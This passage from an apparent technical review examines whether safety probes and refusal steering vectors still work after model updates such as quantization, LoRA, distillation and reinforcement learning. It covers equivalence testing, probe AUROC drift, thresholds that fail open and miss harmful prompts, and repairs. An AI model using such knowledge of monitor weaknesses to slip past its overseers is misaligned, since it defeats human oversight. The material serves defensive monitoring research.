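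At 40% variability this allows a true ratio between about 71% and 141%, though the estimated ratio must still fall between 80% and 125%. For drugs with a narrow therapeutic index, where small changes in dose can cause harm, the draft requires a product to pass a scaled test and also meet the ordinary limits. It also calls for a check that the new product's measurements are not much more variable than the old one's. FDA (2026) listed additional information on scaling for both kinds of drug when it announced the final guidance.

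AI benchmarks are often noisy only because they have too few prompts, in which case it is better to run more prompts than to widen the margin. The wider margin is reasonable for a highly variable drug because patients already experience large swings between doses. It makes sense for a model only if the source model's behaviour varies that much from run to run and users already tolerate it.

### When only a loss matters

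Equivalence tests guard against changes in both directions. A *non-inferiority test* checks only that the new condition is not worse than the old one by more than the margin, so it needs just one of the two one-sided tests. For example, FDA recommends this approach for generic versions of opioids designed to be hard to abuse, because the generic must deter abuse at least as well as the original.

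A non-inferiority test suits a probe's true-positive rate, since catching more harmful requests is welcome. But the developer should test the false-positive rate as well, because a probe can catch more harmful requests by flagging more of everything, as the toy probe did when every score rose by 2. An equivalence test is usually better for a steering vector's effect on refusals, because a stronger effect can mean more needless refusals. With either test, small losses can add up over several updates if each update is compared only with the one before it.

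Either test can also pass because the study could not detect a difference. When the FDA compares products by their clinical effects, it recommends a third group of patients who take a placebo, and both products must beat the placebo. In an AI test, running both models without the intervention serves the same purpose. If a successor refuses 99% of the test prompts without steering, a steering vector that has stopped working will still seem equivalent.

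### Churn in paired results

When a developer runs the same prompts on two model versions, some results change from pass to fail (losses) and others from fail to pass (gains). The *net change* is gains minus losses, and *churn* is gains plus losses, both as a share of all prompts. In the earlier example with 100 prompts, six losses and two gains give a net change of −4 percentage points and a churn of 8%.

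*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) measured both quantities in 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one benchmark task. The models had between 1.3 and 405 billion parameters. Median churn was 12.0%, about five times the median net change in accuracy of 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, out of 198 questions, the compressed model got 34 wrong that the original got right, and 34 right that the original got wrong.

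These comparisons come from public leaderboard records and one vendor's releases, and they measure correct answers rather than refusals or alarms. Quantization is also one of the milder updates. The 12% figure is a useful starting point for planning, but a developer carrying a safety intervention across a larger update has to measure churn between the old and new models.

The test itself can cause some of the apparent churn. When Singh changed only the prompt format or the scoring rule for one small model, between 21% and 46% of results changed. On a larger set of maths questions, switching between two standard scoring rules raised the model's measured accuracy from 23% to 57% on the same outputs. The stricter rule rejected answers such as "$18" because of the dollar sign. Before testing for equivalence, a developer should check that both models receive the same prompts and that the scoring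 works equally well on both.

Which results changed also matters for safety. If a new version starts refusing 50 questions about picking locks and starts answering 50 about making nerve agents, the total number of refusals stays the same. An equivalence test on that total would not detect the change, so the developer should inspect the questions that the new version no longer refuses and test the most dangerous categories separately.

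### How many prompts a test needs

Each prompt contributes −1, 0 or +1 to the net change. If the true net change is zero, the variance of these values is the churn, d, so the standard error over n prompts is √(d/n). Singh uses this to plan sample sizes:

n = ((z(1−α) + z(1−β)) · √d / m)²

In this formula, α is the accepted risk of wrongly declaring equivalence, usually 5%, and β is the risk of failing to declare it when there is no true difference. The test's *power* is 1 − β, and the FDA recommends at least 80%. At 5% risk and 80% power, the two z-values are 1.645 and 0.842. With 12% churn and a margin of 2 points, the formula gives 1,855 prompts. Treating the two models' results as unrelated samples would raise the number to 7,722, because that ignores how often the models agree.

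However, Singh presents 1,855 as the number of prompts needed for TOST, when it is the number for a non-inferiority test. With 1,855 prompts and no true difference, the estimate has a 20% chance of falling too low to pass and a 20% chance of falling too high. A non-inferiority test fails only if the estimate is too low, so its power is 80%, but TOST fails in both cases, so its power is 60%. For TOST to have 80% power, the chance of failure on each side must be 10%. This replaces z(1−β) with z(1−β/2), or 1.282, and raises the requirement to about 2,570 prompts.

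Singh explains in the appendix that z(1−α) should be one-sided because TOST runs each of its tests at the 5% level. This is correct for the α term, but the β term is still too small. Singh also warns that using the two-sided value for α would have inflated every sample size by about 27%. Those larger samples would have given about 75% power, which is closer to the target.

The table gives the number of prompts needed for 80% power if churn is 12% and the true net change is zero.

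| Margin | Non-inferiority | Equivalence (TOST) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,420 | 10,277 |
| 2 points | 1,855 | 2,570 |
| 3 points | 825 | 1,142 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. A real loss also raises the number, because more prompts are needed to distinguish that loss from the margin. If the successor is 1 point worse and the margin is 2 points, either test needs about 7,400 prompts. The developer should fix the number in advance, since adding prompts until the test passes would raise the risk of a false pass above 5%.

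Singh also audited published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. Of 17 claims from research papers, model cards and vendor documents, 16 were eligible. None of these stated a margin in advance or came with the item-by-item results for the tasks in question, which an outsider would need to repeat the comparison. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six cited a measured result.

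The evaluations behind these claims were often large enough, though. Singh could assess 11 of them against a margin of 2 points, using typical churn from similar comparisons because none of the sources reported their own. Ten had enough test items. The paper that introduced the compression method GPTQ had 1,838 and needed 2,010. Singh treated this shortfall as uncertain because the requirement would be only 1,364 with lower but still plausible churn. The corrected formula raises that lower figure to about 1,890, so the GPTQ evaluation falls slightly short even then, while the other ten still pass at typical churn. The main problem is that these claims came with no standard and no way for outsiders to check the result.

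Singh also compressed four models with two methods, using five random samples of calibration text, and tested them on two benchmarks. In five of the eight model-benchmark pairs, which method did better depended on the sample. A re-derived probe or steering vector also depends on the examples used to build it. A single rebuild on the successor may do well by chance, so it is worth repeating the recipe with several samples.

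### Rare failures and the rule of three

The formulas above break down when failures are very rare. If no result changes in 1,000 prompts, the estimated churn and its standard error are both zero, so the 90% interval shrinks to a single point, wrongly implying that 1,000 prompts can establish the churn rate with certainty.

The *rule of three* gives a more sensible answer. If failures occur at rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. So if n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. With no changes in 1,000 prompts, churn is below about 0.3%, and the net change can't be larger than the churn.

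If none of 300 patients has a particular side effect, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 1% on its rate. To show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in n trials raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n.

The trials also have to be independent, and those in AI test sets often are not. Suppose a developer writes 20 jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards, and makes 50 paraphrases of each. If the paraphrases of each jailbreak succeed or fail together, the 1,000 prompts amount to only 20 trials. If none of them succeeds, the test shows only that the failure rate is below about 14%, rather than 0.3%. Even that bound applies only to jailbreaks like the ones in the test, and real attackers will look for different ones.

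## Whether a frozen probe still separates harmful from harmless prompts

An update can make a frozen probe's scores for harmful and harmless prompts overlap more, which lowers its AUROC. This is more serious than a shift in all the scores, because moving the threshold can't fix the overlap.

The usual way to avoid both problems is to train a new probe for every model. According to Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, this takes labelled examples and a new choice of probe design, though larger models may need fewer labels. When they trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, the probe for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its lowest achievable error, while the probe for the 72-billion-parameter version needed about 240.

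### Quantization and fine-tuning

Duan ran the largest test of frozen probes so far, on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes detected harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and requests that a model should refuse. Each probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers, and Duan trained five versions of each probe on different subsamples of the data.

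The twelve updates were five kinds of quantization, three LoRA adapters, the same three adapters merged into the weights, and QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a 4-bit model. Three of the quantized versions were not publicly available for Gemma. That left 2,520 combinations of model, monitored property, update, layer and training subsample. Before the full run, Duan defined a "big drop" as a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05, and an operational failure as an AUROC below 0.70 after the update.

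| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three families) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The contrast is large and appears in both models. But many of the 2,520 cells share the same model, prompts and adapter, so they provide less evidence than 2,520 independent cells would. The two LoRA rows are nearly duplicates, with almost exactly the same cells failing in both. This overlap shows that the change in weights causes the damage, however the operator serves the adapter.

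Big drops occurred in 57% of cells for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal. These figures include quantization, which caused only 16 of the 768 big drops. The rate after fine-tuning alone must therefore be at least 82% for personal information, between 50% and 54% for harmful requests, and at most 12% for refusal.

Probes for harmful requests failed mainly after safety-related fine-tuning and kept working well after the privacy adapter. That fits the idea that a probe is most likely to fail when the update trains the model on the monitored behaviour. The refusal probes are a counterexample, because they mostly kept working after safety training.

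### Repairing a probe, and predicting which ones need it

The information a failed probe relied on is usually still in the model. Across 42 cells, new probes that Duan trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

Duan also repaired old probes without any new labels. The method, *realignment*, runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that maps the new activations back towards the old ones. The frozen probe then takes Ah as input instead of the new activation h. Of the 216 cells in this experiment, 111 needed repair, and realignment repaired all of them, though the standard was fairly low: a cell counted as repaired if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC. The best realigned probes for harmful requests did much better than that, reaching 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951 before the update. Random rotations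 and maps fitted to mismatched prompts failed badly, so the repair depends on matching pairs of activations. An operator therefore has to keep the old model, or at least its stored activations.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) separately found that a similar map restored probe performance in all nine cases, while a rotation alone corrected only about half of the drift. The paper also describes models in which even newly trained probes lost accuracy. Realignment can't help there because the model no longer holds the information.

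Another approach is to build probes that depend less on a model's own coordinates. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each prompt by the angles between its activation and those of a fixed set of reference prompts. After the models were fine-tuned on refusals, the multi-layer version of their probe lost 0.033 to 0.042 of AUROC on Qwen2.5-3B and at most 0.012 on Qwen2.5-7B. Shire and Kim report that ordinary probes lost 0.051 to 0.097 on average.

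Duan also trained a model to predict which probes would fail, using only information available before anyone tests the update, including the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and the geometry of the old activations. When an entire family of updates was left out of the training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For an unseen model the advantage was much smaller, 0.67 against 0.64. With a correlation of 0.7, a probe could still easily fail unexpectedly, and Duan recommends using the predictor only to decide which probes to retest first.

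### Distilled and instruction-tuned successors

Much heavier updates sometimes damage a probe less. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models (Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B) and applied each probe unchanged to two successors, the DeepSeek-R1 distilled model and the developer's instruction-tuned model.

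The training prompts came from XSTest, which pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones that use the same alarming words, such as questions about how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person. Tsatsos tested each probe on prompt types it had not been trained on. The original AUROCs were between 0.878 and 0.931. They changed by −0.011 to +0.010 on the distilled models and by −0.006 to +0.027 on the instruction-tuned ones.

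Tsatsos correctly describes the XSTest result as similar observed accuracy rather than demonstrated equivalence. He also ran the probes on OR-Bench, a separate benchmark that includes benign prompts written to sound harmful, where the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The lowest bound of any 95% confidence interval was −0.026, so all eight successors would have passed a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.05. But nobody set that margin in advance, and three of the four probes started below 0.75 on this benchmark, which was too low to qualify for Duan's analysis and left them less room to get worse.

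### How a probe can survive a rotation

This stability is surprising because the activations changed. Tsatsos measured the *safety direction*, which points from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, and found it had rotated by 17° to 35°. Under distillation, directions built from labels unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC.

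A linear probe measures an activation's position along one line, set by the probe's weights, and ignores movement at right angles to it. Suppose the activations for harmful and harmless prompts are centred 4 units apart from east to west, with equal scatter in every direction, and the probe measures only east–west position. If an update rotates the line between the two centres by 30°, the centres remain 4 units apart, but their east–west separation falls to 4 × cos 30°, or about 3.5. The old probe therefore keeps 87% of the separation. A 90° rotation would leave it with none, as happened with the toy probe earlier.

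AUROC falls even more slowly than the separation. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, and their averages are d spreads apart, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. An AUROC of 0.93 corresponds to d = 2.09. A 30° rotation reduces d to 1.81, which only lowers the AUROC to 0.90. Under these assumptions the rotation would have to reach about 37° to cause one of Duan's big drops, and every rotation that Tsatsos measured was smaller.

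On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe could achieve, slightly more than the 82% to 86% this calculation predicts from the angles. This is possibly because a probe's weights don't point exactly along the safety direction, so part of the rotation may have been at right angles to them. Tsatsos treats this as exploratory, and the instruction-tuned models don't show the same pattern.

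Harmful and harmless prompts were also a little easier to separate in the successors than in their base models, which hid part of the loss from reusing the old probe. The old probe's AUROC was 0.006 to 0.033 lower than that of a new probe trained on the same successor.

Distillation may still make harmful and harmless prompts harder to separate than instruction tuning does. *UpSafe°C* (2025) reports that probes trained directly on R1-distilled models separated the two less consistently than probes trained on the instruction-tuned versions. Tsatsos's newly trained probes also separated them less well on the distilled models in three of the four families, as measured on XSTest.

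### Harmful requests or alarming words

A probe can also appear stable because it detects something easy, such as the wording of the prompts. Tsatsos checked this by training classifiers on the prompt text alone. On XSTest, the best classifier, which used short sequences of characters, reached an AUROC of 0.728, well below the probes. On OR-Bench it reached 0.640, while the probes on the base models scored between 0.669 and 0.840. The probe for Llama-3.1-8B beat the text classifier by only 0.03.

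At their default threshold, the probes on the base models flagged 29% to 42% of the benign OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. So the signal that survived the update was partly sensitivity to alarming language.

The choice of harmless test prompts is important. When Tsatsos compared toxic prompts with ordinary instructions, every probe on a base model scored at least 0.944. An undated forum post, *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, tested a similarly easy comparison on checkpoints from Olmo's training and found very high AUROCs even near initialization, when the model had learned almost nothing. If a nearly untrained network can pass a test, passing it is weak evidence that an update has left a probe undamaged. Wu and Wei found that the labels in many public safety datasets can be guessed from the words alone, so they built pairs of examples that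 differ only in the words that decide the label.

### Reinforcement learning

There is less evidence on reinforcement learning. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tested checkpoints trained from the same base models with reinforcement learning alone. Their activations were almost identical to the originals, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. AUROC changed by at most 0.002. This doesn't show that probes survive reinforcement learning in general, since these models had barely changed.

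Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, found that the accuracy of a probe frozen on the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The accuracy of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. In these tests, the model read a list that paired names with tasks, then distracting text and a question about one name. The probes had to identify the matching task, not harmful prompts.

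Refitting therefore removed about half of the frozen probe's loss. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that this comparison can't show how much of the loss came from rotation and how much from lost information. Elsewhere in the paper, a refitted probe shows no detectable trend during this kind of training, so the size of the remaining loss is also uncertain. The result comes from a single training run, and the paper's public release does not include the underlying data.

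Shire and Kim summarise an anonymous submission, *Fighting the drift*, that followed frozen probes through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on two models. Most of the gap between frozen and refitted probes appeared after the supervised stage.

### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in several ways. In Shire and Kim's results, as in those of Tsatsos, frozen probes still separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as before, even though the false-positive rate often changed a lot.

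| Study | What the probe detects | Tokens read | Update | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan | Four safety-related properties | Last | LoRA | Median AUROC −0.037 |
| Tsatsos | Unsafe requests | Average of last 8 | Distillation | AUROC −0.011 to +0.010 |
| Shire and Kim | Harmful requests | Average of whole prompt | 16 public updates | AUROC at most 0.006 either way |
| Shire and Kim | Harmful requests | Average of whole prompt | LoRA | Median AUROC −0.009 |
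| Ravulapalli and Chadha | Task paired with a name | Last | Reinforcement learning | Accuracy −0.150 |

Duan tested quantization and fine-tuning on the same probes, so the difference between their effects is well supported. Duan's explanation is plausible but untested: quantization is designed to preserve a model's outputs, while fine-tuning can shift its activations freely. The amount of training doesn't explain the other disagreements. Distillation used 800,000 examples but did less damage than Duan's small adapters. Shire and Kim predicted that the loss of AUROC would grow as they trained an adapter for 25, 100 and 400 steps, but it did not.

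**Property monitored.** Duan tested all four properties on the same updates, so the differences between them are real, but the AUROC scale exaggerates some of them. The refusal probes started at a median of 0.993 and the personal-information probes at 0.848. If both lost a fifth of their separation, the formula above gives a fall of 0.018 for refusal and 0.053 for personal information, and only the personal-information drop counts as big. A rough calculation from Duan's median results suggests that the probes lost about 8% of their separation for refusal, 12% for harmful requests and high-stakes situations, and 31% for personal information, which makes personal information the likely outlier. Duan conjectures that such fine-grained features lie in directions that fine-tuning easily displaces. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates also trained the model to handle personal information differently.

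The property can't be the whole explanation, because Duan's refusal probes, Tsatsos's probes, and Bakker and Louizos's probes all used XSTest. Bakker and Louizos followed Duan's setup, but their ordinary probes got worse after refusal training, whereas Duan's had been stable.

The choice of layer probably accounts for some of the gap. Duan averaged over six fixed layers, including some that a developer might never use, while Shire and Kim chose the layer that worked best on the old model. At other layers, Shire and Kim found AUROC losses of up to 0.106.

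Averaging over many tokens might make a probe more robust than reading one, but nobody has isolated this effect. When Shire and Kim switched to the last position of the formatted prompt, one AUROC fell by 0.048, but they also reselected the layer and regularisation, so either of those could have caused the drop. In a small check of 12 cells, Duan found a larger drop for probes that read the model's response (0.082) than for those that read the prompt (0.030).

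**Regularisation** penalises large probe weights, which discourages a probe from relying on quirks of its training data. Shire and Kim used a strong penalty. With their software's weaker default, the worst loss at any layer grew from 0.106 to 0.157. But Tsatsos used the same default and found stable probes, so a weak penalty is not enough to cause failure.

Shire and Kim describe the difference between their LoRA results and Duan's as unexplained, because the models, data, tasks and amounts of training all differed. Nobody can yet tell from a probe's design whether it will still work after an update, so a developer has to test it on the new model by scoring labelled prompts at the layer and token positions that the deployed probe uses. These prompts must include harmless ones that sound dangerous.

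## Whether a frozen probe still raises alarms at the intended rate

After a model update, a frozen probe can rank prompts as well as before and still raise far too many or too few alarms. The operator sets the threshold using the scores of harmless prompts on the source model. If the update shifts those scores, a different share of harmless prompts will reach the threshold.

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold of 2.326 flags 1% of them. Suppose also that harmful prompts score 3 points higher on average, with the same spread. The table shows what happens if an update adds the same amount to every score.

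| Change in every score | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.983 |
| −0.5 | 0.24% | 57% | 0.983 |

The upward shift adds about 24,000 false alarms per million harmless requests. The downward shift is more dangerous because the probe now misses 43% of harmful prompts instead of 25%, and an operator who tracks only false alarms would think the probe had improved. The same upward shift also increases the false-positive rate by a larger factor at stricter thresholds. A shift of +0.5 multiplies a 5% rate by 2.5, a 1% rate by 3.4 and a 0.1% rate by 4.8.

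*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) used artificial scores to compare two kinds of damage. Shifting all the scores cut accuracy at a fixed threshold from 73.5% to 55.0% and left AUROC unchanged. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift. When Varshney instead weakened the signal relative to the noise, a new threshold recovered only 17% to 37% of the loss. Because the scores were artificial, the results can't show how often real updates cause either kind of damage.

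### Eighteen tests on public models

Shire and Kim tested 16 updates between public checkpoints. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts on the older checkpoint, set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied both unchanged to the newer one. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for a total of 18 cases. In each case they trained five probes and split the harmless prompts 1,000 times, using one part to set the threshold and the other to test it. The rates below are averages over those splits.

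In their terms, a threshold *fails closed* if the false-positive rate at least doubles and *fails open* if it falls to half or less. Ten of the 18 cases failed closed and one failed open. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the probes counted as stale by Duan's AUROC criteria. The table shows nine of the 18 cases.

| Update | Phase | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
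|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 1 | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 1 | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 1 | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1 | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 2 | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
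| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| OLMo 2 7B, supervised fine-tuning to DPO | 2 | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Tulu 3 8B, supervised fine-tuning to DPO | 2 | 0.78 | 82.5% → 77.8% | 0.987 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The false-positive rate rose most between the base and instruct versions of Mistral-7B v0.1, from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table gives a slightly larger increase because it averages the ratios from the separate divisions.) If the scores were normally distributed and their spread had not changed, a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations would cause this rise.

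The only case that failed open was the next release of the same instruct model. The probe caught half as many harmful prompts as before, although AUROC fell by only 0.004. The formatted prompts were identical for both versions, so the chat format can't be the cause, but the release changed both the model's configuration and its weights. A single case can't show how common this kind of failure is.

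A factor of two is a loose standard. Only five of the 18 ratios lie between 0.8 and 1.25, the limits regulators use for average bioequivalence. But four of the ten fail-closed cases were close enough to the cut-off that they fell below it under some divisions of the prompts.

Nonlinear probes can fail this way too. When Shire and Kim replaced the linear probes with small neural networks in the nine Phase 1 cases, the false-positive rate at least doubled in seven, compared with eight for the linear probes.

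When a threshold fails closed, the consequences depend on what an alarm does. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that probes work well as a first stage before a more expensive classifier. If the false alarm rate rises from 1% to 15%, that classifier receives 15 times as many harmless requests, which is expensive but may not affect users much. If the probe blocks requests itself, it refuses 15% of harmless requests. A second classifier doesn't help when the threshold fails open, because it never receives the harmful requests that the probe misses.

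### Why the two phases can't be pooled

Eight of the nine cases failed in Phase 1, compared with three of nine in Phase 2. Phase 1 mostly tested the step from a base model to an instruct model, and Phase 2 mostly tested later updates, so that first step may do more damage.

The phases differ in other ways too. In Phase 1, both models read the raw text of each prompt, and the probe averaged over all of it. In Phase 2, the instruct models read prompts in their chat format, and the probe averaged over only the user's message. Most of the Phase 1 cases also used a different dataset. Shire and Kim chose the Phase 2 updates by a rule written in advance, but had no such rule for Phase 1. This design does not separate the effects of these differences, and 11 failures in 18 cases is not an estimate of how often updates break thresholds in general.

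How the probe reads the prompt may matter a lot. When Shire and Kim repeated Phase 2 with probes that read only the last position of the formatted prompt, three updates failed open and none failed closed. These probes also used newly chosen layers and regularisation, but the result still shows that two probes for the same property can fail in opposite directions after the same update.

Some separate evidence suggests that updates to post-trained models move the false-positive rate less than updates to base models do. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous submission, *The base case*, that found this after freezing thresholds set for a 5% rate on OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B.

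### Which results were predictions

Shire and Kim registered 107 predictions by committing them, with dates, to their own repository rather than a public registry. Of these, 69 held, 32 failed or lacked support, and six had no clear outcome or were never tested. At least 16 of the failed predictions overestimated the effect.

No registered prediction covers the failure counts above. Shire and Kim set the cut-offs at 2 and 0.5 after seeing the first Phase 1 scores, and did not sort the 18 cases into categories until they had all the scores. This left some room to choose a flattering cut-off, but the choice of cut-off can't explain a fifteenfold rise.

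Training on safety data disturbed the threshold more than general training did, which confirmed one of the registered predictions. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B v0.1 with LoRA on either general instructions or a safety dataset. The average error in the false-positive rate, measured on a log scale, was 5.5 to 5.8 times as large after safety training as after general training. Like the loss of AUROC, this error did not grow with more training steps.

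The safety adapters seemed to move harmless prompts towards the probe's harmful side. That fits the idea that a probe is most at risk when an update trains the model on the behaviour the probe monitors, but each dataset had only one training run. A second safety dataset gave similar results, though it contained some of the test prompts.

### A model with two numbers

An update can change the spread of the scores as well as their mean. In the example with normal scores, suppose the mean for harmless prompts rises to 0.3 and the standard deviation to 1.1. The higher mean alone would raise the false-positive rate from 1% to 2.1%, and the wider spread alone would raise it to 1.7%. Together they raise it to 3.3%.

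Shire and Kim tested whether these two changes are enough to explain what happened in real models. Their *two-moment model* takes each harmless prompt's old score x and moves it to

x′ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the values after it. With the numbers above, an old score of 2 becomes 2.5 and crosses the threshold. The model then counts how many of the moved scores reach the threshold. It doesn't assume that the scores are normal, because it keeps the shape of the old distribution.

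In Phase 2, the model predicted the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 combinations of update and layer (90.5%). Shire and Kim had predicted at least 80% before any Phase 2 test scores existed. But the rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5 in 41 combinations, so a forecast of no change would have been equally close in 65% of cases. The other 22 combinations are a better test. The model was within a factor of 1.5 in 17 of them, compared with nine for a version that used only the change in the mean.

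The model explains a change after the fact. It calculates the false-positive rate on a set of prompts from those prompts' new scores, so anyone who can run it could count the false alarms instead.

### Checking the rate without new labels

The *estimated-rate check* uses the same two numbers, but takes them from the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold. Shire and Kim then tested its verdict on other harmless prompts. The operator runs the stored prompts through the successor, finds the new mean and standard deviation, and calculates

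G = Q((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Q((T − μ₀)/σ₀)

Here T is the threshold and Q(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution above z. The check raises a warning if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. It would raise one in the example above, where G is 3.3.

Shire and Kim compared this check with simpler and more general ones on 156 combinations of Phase 1 case and layer. On average, 103 of these were damaged, meaning that the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved. Most of these results are descriptive, but Shire and Kim had registered a prediction that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would clear fewer undamaged combinations than the estimated-rate check, and it did.

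| Check | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated-rate check | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| AUROC rule based on Duan's criteria | 1.9% | 100% |

The AUROC rule missed nearly everything because it tests for a different kind of damage. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flags too much because it detects changes anywhere in the distribution, including many that don't affect the share of scores above the threshold.

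Counting the stored prompts above the threshold works about as well as the estimated-rate check and is easier to understand, so it is the natural default. The estimate may be more useful when there are few stored prompts. With a 1% threshold, only about two of 200 prompts score above it, too few for a reliable count, whereas the estimate uses the mean and standard deviation of all 200. Shire and Kim predicted that, with 200 prompts, the estimate would separate damaged from undamaged combinations better than counting, and it did.

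Both methods can fail on individual updates. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimated-rate check found only about one in three of the few damaged layers. The results also apply only to prompts like the stored ones. When Phi-3-mini became Phi-3.5-mini, the false-positive rate on ordinary test prompts rose by a factor of 1.17, but the probe flagged 2.18 times as many of XSTest's safe prompts, which sound dangerous. Tsatsos found a similar problem on the distilled models. At the default threshold, the old probes flagged 38–68% of the benign OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful, compared with 29–42% on the base models. Stored prompts should therefore include a separate set of safe prompts that sound harmful.

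### Repairing the false-positive rate

The simplest repair is to keep the probe and choose a new threshold. The operator runs the stored harmless prompts through the successor and sets the threshold at the score that 1% of them reach. Shire and Kim tested this and several other repairs on the nine Phase 1 cases. A result of 1 in the table means the repaired probe flagged exactly 1% of harmless prompts.

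| Repair | False-positive rate ÷ target |
|---|---|
| New threshold from 1,000 stored harmless prompts | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| New threshold from 1,000 fresh harmless prompts | 0.96 to 1.02 |
| New threshold that flags the same share of live traffic as before | 0.98 to 1.09 if the share of harmful traffic is stable |
| New averages and spreads for the probe's inputs, from its original training prompts | 1.01 to 1.71 |
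| New averages and spreads for the probe's inputs, from live traffic | 4.7 to 24.4 |
| Realignment by ridge regression | Off by more than a factor of 1.5 in 9 of 9 cases |
| Realignment by rotation | Off by more than a factor of 1.5 in 6 of 9 cases |

The two repairs that use live traffic fail for different reasons. Keeping the share of flagged traffic constant works only if the share of harmful requests is also constant. If harmful requests rise from 1% to 5% of traffic, they take up most of the allowed alarms and raise the threshold. The false-positive rate then falls to between 12% and 31% of its target, and on one dataset the probe catches only 21% to 23% of harmful prompts.

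The probe subtracts an average from each of its inputs. Half of its training prompts were harmful, but almost all live traffic is harmless, so recomputing the average from live traffic makes harmless prompts score as more harmful than before.

Duan recovered lost AUROC through realignment, which maps the new activations to the old ones. Realignment is less suited to restoring a false-positive rate, because a strict threshold requires a very accurate map. If scores are normally distributed and the threshold is set for a 1% false-positive rate, a mean that is 0.2 standard deviations too high raises the rate to about 1.7%.

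Shire and Kim predicted that realignment would leave the alarm rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in at least six of nine cases. With ridge regression, as predicted, all nine cases were off by that much in each of Phase 1, Phase 2 and the LoRA experiments. Rotation did better than they expected outside Phase 1, with four of nine cases off in Phase 2 and three of nine in the LoRA experiments. An operator who needs realignment because harmful and harmless scores overlap should still set a new threshold afterwards.

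The results for new thresholds are descriptive, and they are averages over many divisions of the prompts. An operator sets the threshold only once. With 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% target, the threshold depends on about ten of them, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for the number of harmless prompts needed to estimate a false-positive rate p to within a relative error r:

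n ≈ 4/(r²p)

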